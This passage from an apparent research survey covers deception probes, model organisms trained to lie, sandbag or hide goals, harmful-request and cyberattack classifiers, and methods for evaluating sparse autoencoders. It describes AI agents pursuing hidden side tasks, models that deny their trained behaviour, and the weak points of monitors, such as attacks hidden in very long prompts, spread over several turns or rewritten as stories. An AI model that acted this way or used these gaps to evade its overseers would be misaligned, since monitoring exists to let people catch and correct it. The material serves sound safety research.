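The team should report every transfer score, along with the mean and the minimum, because the mean can hide a low score. If nine scores are 0.98 and the tenth is 0.55, the mean is still 0.94. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) applied one probing method to 31 open models. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84, but individual results ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Even a full table of scores covers few kinds of shift. If a probe passes on ten held-out datasets drawn at random from the situations it will meet, it could still fail in about 26% of those situations,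 because a probe with that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing all ten tests ($0.74^{10}\approx0.05$). Published benchmarks are not a random sample of those situations, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Finally, the team has to fix the alarm threshold before it sees the new data, then report both recall and the false-alarm rate on that data. If every score rises by the same amount on the new data, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but a threshold that used to give 1% false alarms may now give 50%.

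### Deception probes on agents

*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, reports the largest test of this kind on current models. Its training set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. In half of the transcripts, the model contradicts an earlier part of the transcript. The researchers made most of the transcripts by appending a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation, followed by a true or a false reply. Other models wrote almost all of the text.

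The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two benchmarks in which an agent carries out an ordinary task over many steps and, in some runs, also follows an instruction to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They ran the probe once with "Yes" and once with "No" as the reply, and used the difference between the two scores. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors, which were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The probes were built on short conversations and other models' words, but they still worked on long agentic tasks and the agent's own words.

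In each model family, all the probes did far worse on the smallest model. On Kimi K3, one of the three largest models, a set of linear probes scored only 0.89, while two designs that combine information across layers and tokens scored 0.98. More training data improved results throughout the range tested, from 3,000 to about 153,000 examples.

The researchers also had to change the inserted question for BashArena, where runs are long and the general question produced false alarms. They asked specifically about actions toward a hidden side task instead. Someone who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect can't adapt the question this way.

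*AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on the runs of agents based on Gemini. Gemini's activations are not public, so the researchers fed records of the runs to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model instead. For outright false statements, the AUROC was 0.979. With a threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. When the target also included concealment and evasive wording, AUROC fell to 0.943 and recall at 2% false alarms fell to 35.9%. This approach lets outsiders monitor a closed model, but GLM's activations can only show how GLM represents a record that looks deceptive, not what Gemini believed.

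### Lies that a model was trained to tell

In most deception datasets, a prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to. An overseer worries more about a model that acquired a hidden aim in training. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this second case using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Theirs include models that fabricate citations when asked about AI safety, that secretly assume the user is a woman, and that underperform on maths questions in English. Each reasons about its behaviour in its chain of thought (the text it writes before answering) and denies it when asked.

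Cooney and colleagues compared two kinds of probe. The older one comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). It was trained on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and it averages its scores over the tokens of an answer. The newer probe reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no" after the question "did you lie in the last message?". Its training examples include models that lie and then either confess or insist they were honest. Cooney and colleagues set both thresholds so that 1% of ordinary answers would trigger an alarm.

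On prompted lies, the older probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the newer one 0.81. On the model organisms, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 there, so their rankings kept some information that the thresholds lost. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 could mean that a probe catches 5% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate.

The model organisms differ from the prompted liars in what they lie about and in having been trained to lie, and either difference could explain the drop. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to assume the user's gender and deny doing so. The older probe was at chance on these prompted lies too, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it. The newer probe reached 0.85, which suggests that its drop on the trained version is due to the training.

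These results cast doubt on some earlier figures. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROC values of 0.96 to 0.999 for strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges a whole answer by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing dataset was 73.2%. *Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), covers prompted and trained lies, and according to Cooney and colleagues, such detectors performed near chance on it in many settings.

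*Telling FIBS* later tested its own probes on seven of the Cooney organisms and one new one, with better results. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that assume a gender, and 0.63 for the maths sandbagger. The larger training set and the use of several layers may explain the improvement, but the two studies also selected their examples differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A much simpler method, asking the model whether it responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies, did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

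The probe's success on the eighth organism depended on which type of user the system prompt described. When the prompt describes a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. The probe detected these denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt describes a free user, the model behaves normally but gives the same denial, and the probe caught only 2% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, with no hidden goal to lie about. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would therefore find no sign of the steering.

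### Why deception is hard to label

If the free-tier persona has no hidden goal, its denial is honest and the probe was right not to flag it. Whether 2% is a failure or a success therefore depends on what the model believed, which nobody can observe directly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken. To lie, a model has to believe the opposite of what it says, and strategic deception also requires an intention to mislead.

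*Telling FIBS* looks only for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intention. It accepts three kinds of evidence for belief, of unequal strength. The first is the context. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user it passed, we can label the statement from the transcript alone. The training set relies mainly on such cases.

The second kind of evidence is the model's answer when it isn't under pressure. The researchers asked the model each exam question ten times and kept the question if the answer was the same every time. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and counted a switch as a lie. But the hint may have persuaded the model, in which case the switch isn't a lie. Cooney and colleagues see the same problem with prompts that ask for role-play, where the model may sincerely adopt the false belief.

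Training is the third kind, and the weakest for most existing model organisms. A model trained to deny something may have learned the denial as a reflex, without any belief that contradicts it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. Asking the models is not reliable either. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many of them, falsely confessed to hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of questions, even when nobody had trained it to have any. The rate was at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

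A better check uses tasks where the belief affects the answer. Cooney and colleagues asked the gender organisms to translate into French a sentence in which the user says they were pleased, which requires a masculine or feminine ending. On new questions of this kind, the organisms based on Qwen 3.6 showed the trained assumption in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. This is good evidence, but it leaves many individual answers uncertain.

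Smith and colleagues pointed out that this kind of testing is also circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need some other way of detecting the lie, so their test sets can contain only lies that some method already detects. In the Cooney study that method was reading the chain of thought, which is partly why a language model that read the chain of thought did best on the model organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

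*Telling FIBS* argues that its probe failed on the maths sandbagger because the model did not believe it had the hidden goal when it denied having it. As evidence, the paper reports that AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 after the researchers showed the model an example of its own sandbagging. But they had kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, and Cooney and colleagues found that their sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The model may therefore have known about its goal, though both readings are possible. Unless researchers decide beforehand which answers count as lies, they can explain any failed test by saying that the model wasn't lying, and no test can count against the probe.

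Labels also limit what a good score means. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected whether the model was working under deceptive instructions, regardless of whether the answer deceived anyone. Such probes are useful for spotting bad instructions, but not for checking a particular answer. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, most work on detection assumes that a deceptive model knows its real goals differ from its stated ones. A model that sincerely believed its harmful actions were right would have no such conflict for a probe to find.

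Many tests also leave out the cases that are hardest to label. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* removes responses that the labelling model classed as ambiguous. In a test on political censorship, *Telling FIBS* used only answers that a judge rated above 90 or below 10 on a deceptiveness scale from 0 to 100. This is reasonable because an uncertain label makes a poor test, but a deployed probe also has to score ambiguous cases, and it will probably do worse on them than its test results suggest.

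### Harmful and high-stakes requests

Harmful requests are easier to label, because the harm is usually visible in the text, but probes for them can still fail badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one dataset of harmless instructions and one of harmful prompts for each classifier. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections. Classifiers trained on the larger models' activations did no better.

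A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. With one training set, the classifier for Gemma 3 27B flagged 21% of harmless requests from a new dataset but, at the same threshold, only 17% of harmful requests from HarmBench, one of the two new collections.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the classifiers had learned. They had a language model replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the rest, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the language model reworded the prompts in a different form, the classifiers judged 83% to 100% of them correctly. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The classifiers had evidently learned typical phrasings and vocabulary. Nothing in the training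 data prevents this when the harmful examples all come from one source and the harmless ones from another.

More varied training data produces better results. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or financial advice. They had GPT-4o invent situations and then write requests for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could recognise by a telltale word. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health, and requests for tool use.

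The mean AUROC over these datasets was above 0.91, so the probes still largely worked when moved from invented requests to real text and new topics. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Particular words could still mislead the probe. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because the question mentioned emergency exit doors, and changed its classification when the researchers deleted "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned to match how GPT-4o labels high-stakes cases, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

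The two studies use different metrics, which may account for part of the contrast. But *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found the same effect of variety within a single study. Probes trained on neutrally worded examples failed when the style changed, but adding only four styles to the training data made them work on unseen styles.

### The probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for cyberattack requests under conditions closer to real use. They set each probe's threshold on validation data containing only short prompts, then applied it unchanged to nine test sets. For ordinary prompts, they trained the probes on data from one Google product and tested them on data from another, using prompts without code for validation and prompts about code for testing. The table gives the error rates of three of their probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted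 to classify the same requests.

| Test set | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
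| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Mean of the five attack sets | 58.8% | 35.9% | 16.5% | 11.5% |

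The biggest failure is on very long prompts, which contain whole code repositories and average more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If harmless tokens score −1 and the 100 tokens of an attack score +10, the attack raises the average of a 900,000-token prompt by about 0.001, which is too small for any usable threshold to detect. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but it also fails on these prompts.

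Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but causes false alarms, because among a million harmless tokens a few will score high by chance. One probe of this type caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe combines the two methods by computing a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and taking the highest. This reduced missed attacks to 3.0% with 1.2% false alarms, even though the probe was trained without any long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

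Attacks spread over several turns remain difficult to detect. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them even though its training data included such conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many. Attacks rewritten as stories were even harder to detect.

Kramár and colleagues combine the nine rates into one weighted error, which is 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Flash. In this average, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That makes sense for a service in which attacks are very rare, but the 2.6% does not show that the probe misses 42.5% of one type of attack. The researchers also picked this probe for further study after comparing designs on the test sets, so its results may be slightly inflated.

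### The case for using probes anyway

Despite these failures, there are good practical reasons to use probes, starting with how little computation they need. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar quality. In the Gemini study, the difference was more than 10,000-fold. A developer can therefore run a probe on every request, whereas checking every request with a second large model could double the cost of the service. Some commercial models are also hard to use as monitors. In *Telling FIBS*, monitors accessed through providers' interfaces did worse than the best open models because the providers blocked many requests.

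Developers can also retrain probes quickly when they discover a failure. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes on a few labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used. Thirty-two examples improved the results, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 examples from the new setting, combining them with the original invented data worked better than using them alone. The dataset that supplied the examples is then no longer held out, so the developer needs another one to measure transfer.

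Probes and text monitors make different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining requests, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower weighted error, though the error bars overlap. McKenzie and colleagues combined their probe with a Llama model they had fine-tuned for the task, and matched that model's results while running it on only 40% of the cases. They also warn that targeted attacks can defeat linear probes, which is another reason not to rely on a probe alone.

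In such a combination, the second monitor never examines a request that the probe confidently scores as harmless. If the first stage were the linear probe from the Gemini study, most attacks in very long prompts would probably get through unchecked, no matter how good the second monitor is. The developer should therefore measure how often the probe confidently scores an attack as harmless, separately for each kind of input, and send the stronger monitor a random sample of the requests it would otherwise skip.

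## Measuring how much a feature library explains

A feature library can fail to explain part of a model in two ways. The SAE may reconstruct the activations poorly, so the library misses some of what the model computes. The written labels may describe the features poorly, which misleads readers about what the model is doing. Researchers usually measure these two problems separately, and a good score on one is no evidence about the other.

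### Variance, loss and compute

The simplest test of an SAE compares the activations with their reconstructions. With $h_i$ for the activation of token $i$, $\hat h_i$ for its reconstruction and $\bar h$ for the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

An SAE with perfect reconstructions scores 1, and one that always returns the average activation scores 0.

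This fraction doesn't show whether the model still works with the reconstructions. To find out, researchers run the model with the reconstructions in place, as they would for coverage, and measure the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered places the result between two reference points:

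$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0-L_M}$$

Here $L_M$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_0$ the loss after setting the layer's activations to zero.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, a figure they report only for completeness. Setting a whole layer to zero ruins the model's predictions, so $L_0$ is very high and even a poor SAE scores well on this measure.

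They prefer to ask how much training compute it would take to get a model with the same loss. If $C(L)$ is the compute at which a model of the same family reaches loss $L$, then

$$\text{compute recovered}=\frac{C(L_{\text{SAE}})}{C(L_M)}$$

For the GPT-4 SAE this was 10%.

Some invented numbers show how 98.2% and 10% can describe the same SAE. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00, the patched model 2.18, and the model with a zeroed layer 12.00. Loss recovered is then 9.82/10, or 98.2%. Language models improve slowly with compute, roughly as $L(C)=L_\infty+aC^{-b}$, where $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of training gets below. Solving for compute gives

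$$\text{compute recovered}=\left(\frac{L_M-L_\infty}{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_\infty}\right)^{1/b}$$

With $L_\infty=0.5$ and $b=0.05$, this is $(1.50/1.68)^{20}$, or about 10%. The exponent of 20 turns a small increase in loss into a large reduction in compute. The other measure depends just as much on its baseline. If we replace the zeroed-layer baseline with a simple model that predicts each token from the one before it and has a loss of 4.00, the same SAE recovers only 91%.

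A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still have most of the same abilities, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the SAE lost nine-tenths of what GPT-4 can do. The patched model may also fail on different inputs from this smaller model. However, the figure is for a single layer, and errors would accumulate if several layers were replaced at once. The SAE was also trained on texts only 64 tokens long, which Gao and colleagues think may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

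Both measures use the average loss, so better predictions on some tokens can hide worse ones on others. Gao and colleagues therefore also use KL divergence, which compares the patched model's predictions with the intact model's and grows with any difference between them. An evaluator can use KL divergence as the distance $d$ in the definition of coverage by computing it for each input and setting a tolerance.

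### Why high variance explained can go with a damaged model

Suppose one direction in the activations accounts for 96% of the variance, and all the others together account for 4%. An SAE that reconstructs only this direction explains 96% of the variance, even though it discards everything the model stored in the others.

For small errors, the change in loss is approximately

$$L(\hat h)-L(h)\approx g^\top(\hat h-h)$$

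where $g$ is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the loss to a change in each direction. A large error does little harm in a direction the later layers ignore, and a small one can do a lot of harm in a direction they rely on. The fraction of variance explained takes no account of $g$.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log by obiohagwu, gives an example from Pythia, a family of small open models. For each model, obiohagwu trained an SAE on a middle layer and allowed it eight active features per token.

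| Model size (parameters) | Variance explained | Cosine similarity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 81.0% | 0.856 | 63% |
| 160 million | 90.7% | 0.869 | 67% |
| 410 million | 96.1% | 0.809 | 73% |

The SAE for the largest model explained nearly all the variance in the model's activations, but replacing those activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 73%. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of the activations and their reconstructions agree, was lowest for this model. The total variance in its middle layer was about 18 times that of the smallest model, and nearly all of it lay along one direction, so an SAE could explain most of the variance and still make large errors in other directions.

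The log is weaker evidence that SAEs get worse as models grow. The uncertainty intervals for the three models overlap, and the author trained the SAEs on only 10 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the increase in loss for the smallest model was about half as large. When the author allowed 32 active features and trained on 100 million tokens, loss increased slightly less for the largest model (8%) than for the smallest (10%). So part of the damage came from training the SAEs too briefly. Variance explained still did not reflect this damage, and the author concludes that an SAE should pass a test of the model's behaviour before anyone uses it as a safety monitor.

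Loss alone isn't a sufficient test either, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without being useful. Reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the length of the activation vector. Gao and colleagues also point out that an SAE with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with only one active feature per token, but its features would have no structure to learn from. Any reconstruction score therefore needs to be reported with the size of the dictionary and the number of features active at a time.

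A feature library's size should exclude dead features, which never become active. In the GPT-4 SAE, 7% of features were dead. Gao and colleagues count only 12 million of the 34 million features in an earlier Anthropic SAE as alive.

### What SAEs leave out

More features generally reduce the error, but not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the reconstruction error of SAEs of different sizes, and the fit improved substantially when they added a constant for error that remains at any size. They suggest that part of the activations may be noise or have some other structure that sparse features can't capture. For a given number of active features, larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

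Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder itself. For each token, they took the error vector $e=h-\hat h$ and tried to predict it from the activation with a linear map:

$$e=Ah+b+r$$

Here $A$ and $b$ are fitted, and $r$ is the part that the linear map can't predict. The map predicted about half of the error vector. A separate linear function of the activation, fitted to predict only the error vector's length, accounted for more than 90% of it. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

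These findings make it less likely that size alone will solve the problem. If the errors fell at random, a larger SAE would probably catch much of what the first one missed. Because they fall on the same contexts, a library with a good average score may consistently fail to explain some contexts. An auditor could still use the activation to estimate how large the error will be on a given token, and treat the library's account of that token with suspicion if the estimate is high.

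The unpredictable part $r$ may differ in kind from the rest. Engels and colleagues searched for better feature values for each activation, but this reduced $r$ very little. Linear transformations of SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it more.

Nobody knows how many features a complete library would need. Anthropic's researchers found millions in the company's model Claude Sonnet, but said they had no estimate of the total and no way of knowing when they had found them all, Axios reported in *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). They said finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had taken.

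Libraries now exist for many more models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing features, lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, as well as Qwen Scope, from Qwen's developer, Alibaba. It also lists several sets of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so their features describe a step in the computation rather than a state. These releases show that the method is widely used. To show that the new libraries explain more than the GPT-4 SAE did, their makers would have to report loss or compute recovered at a stated layer, sparsity and dictionary size.

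### How a language model writes and tests labels

Even a perfect reconstruction leaves the reader with a list of numbered features. Someone has to say what each one stands for, and there are too many for people to label by hand.

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published an automated method, which they applied to neurons in GPT-2. They ran the model on a large collection of texts and recorded how strongly a neuron responded to each token. They showed GPT-4 some excerpts with the activations marked and asked for a short explanation. Then they gave GPT-4 only this explanation and other excerpts, and had it predict the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

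$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation to it.

Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or around 5,200, counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. A low score doesn't show whether the neuron responds to unrelated things, GPT-4 missed a pattern, or the label is right but GPT-4 couldn't predict activations from it. Many researchers took the first to be the main cause and turned to SAE features.

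Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs and made it much cheaper. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens and showed a Llama model 40 short excerpts for each feature. Writing a million labels this way costs about $200. To test the labels, they asked for predictions of whether a feature is active instead of its exact activation at each token. An SAE feature is inactive nearly all the time, so whether it is active is most of what there is to predict.

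They therefore treat a label as a classifier and test it in several ways. In detection, a language model reads the label and a few excerpts, then picks the ones where the feature was active. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting is correct. Suppose a feature responds to American football positions such as "tight end". Detection only requires the scorer to recognise a sentence about a football player, while fuzzing requires it to recognise the right words in that sentence. A label that names the right tokens but ignores their context tends to do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone.

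Other tests rely less on a language model's judgement. Embedding scoring turns the label and the excerpts into vectors and checks whether the label is closer to the excerpts where the feature was active. Surprisal scoring checks whether reading the label first makes those excerpts easier for a language model to predict. Surprisal scoring agreed least with the other three tests.

Some features have no simple pattern in the input. Paulo and colleagues found one that made a Gemma model produce words to do with reputation, although the texts that activated it had no obvious common theme. For such features they propose intervention scoring. They generate text with the feature artificially strengthened, and measure how much more likely a language model considers the label after reading this text than after reading ordinary output:

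$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{text with intervention})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{ordinary text})\big]$$

The measure bears on cause as well as correlation, which matters if an overseer wants to use the feature to change the model's behaviour.

### How bad labels get good scores

A label can score well even if it covers far too much. Gao and colleagues cite an example from the OpenAI project, a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well. It predicts all of these activations but also predicts activity wherever else the word occurs, so it has high recall but low precision (few of the activations it predicts are real). Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

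The choice of test examples hides such errors. Researchers usually test labels on a mixture of the excerpts with the strongest activations and random excerpts. Random excerpts rarely contain near misses such as "the bus stop", so a label that is too broad passes. Paulo and colleagues also note that a feature is typically active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, and most tests don't reproduce that rarity. A label might identify 90% of the contexts in which its feature is active and wrongly accept 5% of the rest. If the feature is active in half of the test excerpts, about 95% of the excerpts the label picks are correct. If the feature is active in only one in 10,000, that share falls to about 0.2%. For the same reason, most alarms are false when attacks are rare.

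Labels can also be too narrow. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the strongest activations, its labels were concise and accurate for those examples but failed on weaker ones. Showing it examples from the whole range of activation strengths produced labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean anything. Researchers should therefore report label scores separately for strong and weak activations.

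Features that are rarely active may never get a proper test. In a Gemma SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. The rare features may be the important ones for safety, because a feature for planning sabotage would hardly ever be active on ordinary web text. The labelling model is also likely to mislabel a feature that tracks something over a whole conversation, because each excerpt it gets is only 32 tokens long.

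### Scoring features without labels

A label can score badly because of the labeller or because of the feature. To separate the two, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, test features without using labels. They show a person or a language model five excerpts, four in which a feature is active and one in which it isn't, and ask which is the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If people can reliably find the intruder, the feature has a pattern they can recognise, whether or not they can put it into words.

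The human participants found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, so a language model can do most of the scoring. But the human participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and they tested only 105 features, all from a model with 135 million parameters. The scores could differ for frontier models or for people who don't study features professionally.

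Their second method, which is faster, turns the excerpts into vectors and checks whether a new active excerpt lies closer to other active excerpts than to inactive ones. Off-the-shelf embedding models did badly at this, so the researchers had to fine-tune one.

They also used intruders to test whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. All five excerpts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four activated it strongly and one weakly, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time. If the feature only marked a concept as present, the result should have been close to the 20% expected by chance. So for many features, a label based on strong activations probably describes the weak ones less well.

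These methods test something narrower than label scores do. They can show that a feature has a recognisable pattern, but an auditor still needs the feature's label, which may be wrong even if the feature scores 100%.

### Random models and repeated training

An SAE may pick up structure in the text itself without having found anything the model learned. To check, researchers train the same SAE on a model with random weights. This model has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different activations, so a feature for the word "stop" can appear in it and get a good label score. Researchers who ran this control found that the usual aggregate metrics often don't show whether an SAE has captured anything beyond such features. This may be because text already mixes many sparse patterns, which a random network largely preserves. Some features from trained models did clearly depend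 on learned computation.

The random-model control serves the same purpose for SAEs as Hewitt and Liang's random tags do for probes. If 70% of the labels pass for a trained model and 60% for a random one, only the 10-point difference is evidence about what the model learned. Comparing the features that matter most to an overseer one by one is better still, because an average over thousands of single-word features can hide a few complex ones.

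Another control is to train the SAE twice with different random starting values and see whether it finds the same features. Researchers match each feature from one run with the most similar feature from the other and average the cosine similarities. This average needs a baseline too, because some of the thousands of random directions will be similar by chance. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions has an average cosine similarity of about 0.14.

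*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a paper at ICML 2026, compared the similarity between training runs with the similarity for random dictionaries. When training was short, the reconstruction error could appear to have settled while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the feature directions agree more, but agreement in when the features were active and what they did lagged behind. The paper recommends reporting all of these measures together.

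If two runs produce different features, a missing feature in one library is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The features may still be meaningful, because each run may have found a sample of a much larger set of real features, or the runs may have split the same concepts in different ways. But an overseer cannot rely on an audit that finds no deception feature with one random seed if it might find one with another.

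### The dispute over neurons

Researchers use SAEs because single neurons seemed illegible. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that concepts have to share neurons. In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who is now at the AI startup Goodfire, argued instead that most apparent jumbles of concepts have a unifying idea that researchers overlooked.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He now reads it as a detector for V shapes, an explanation that makes predictions "cats and cars" does not. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

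For language models, Cammarata describes neurons that acquire related meanings during training. One began by detecting "iy", went on to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.)

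The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70%. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from the 2023 result. Part of the difference can be explained by the criterion, which changed from whether a label could predict a neuron's activations to whether someone found a main meaning for the neuron.

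Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. When he includes more weak activations, he finds more related meanings per neuron. When he counts only strong ones, he estimates from fairly small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He considers the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper has yet to appear.

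Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. This is hard to settle by looking at examples, because a determined reader can find a common theme in many sets of texts. Settling it would require testing whether the labels predict a neuron's activity on new text, including text that almost fits the label. Other methods assume the opposite of Cammarata's view. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language-model agents to divide a neuron's activations into clusters and explain each separately, so one neuron may have a cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Whether these count as two meanings or as variants of one is partly a matter of convention.

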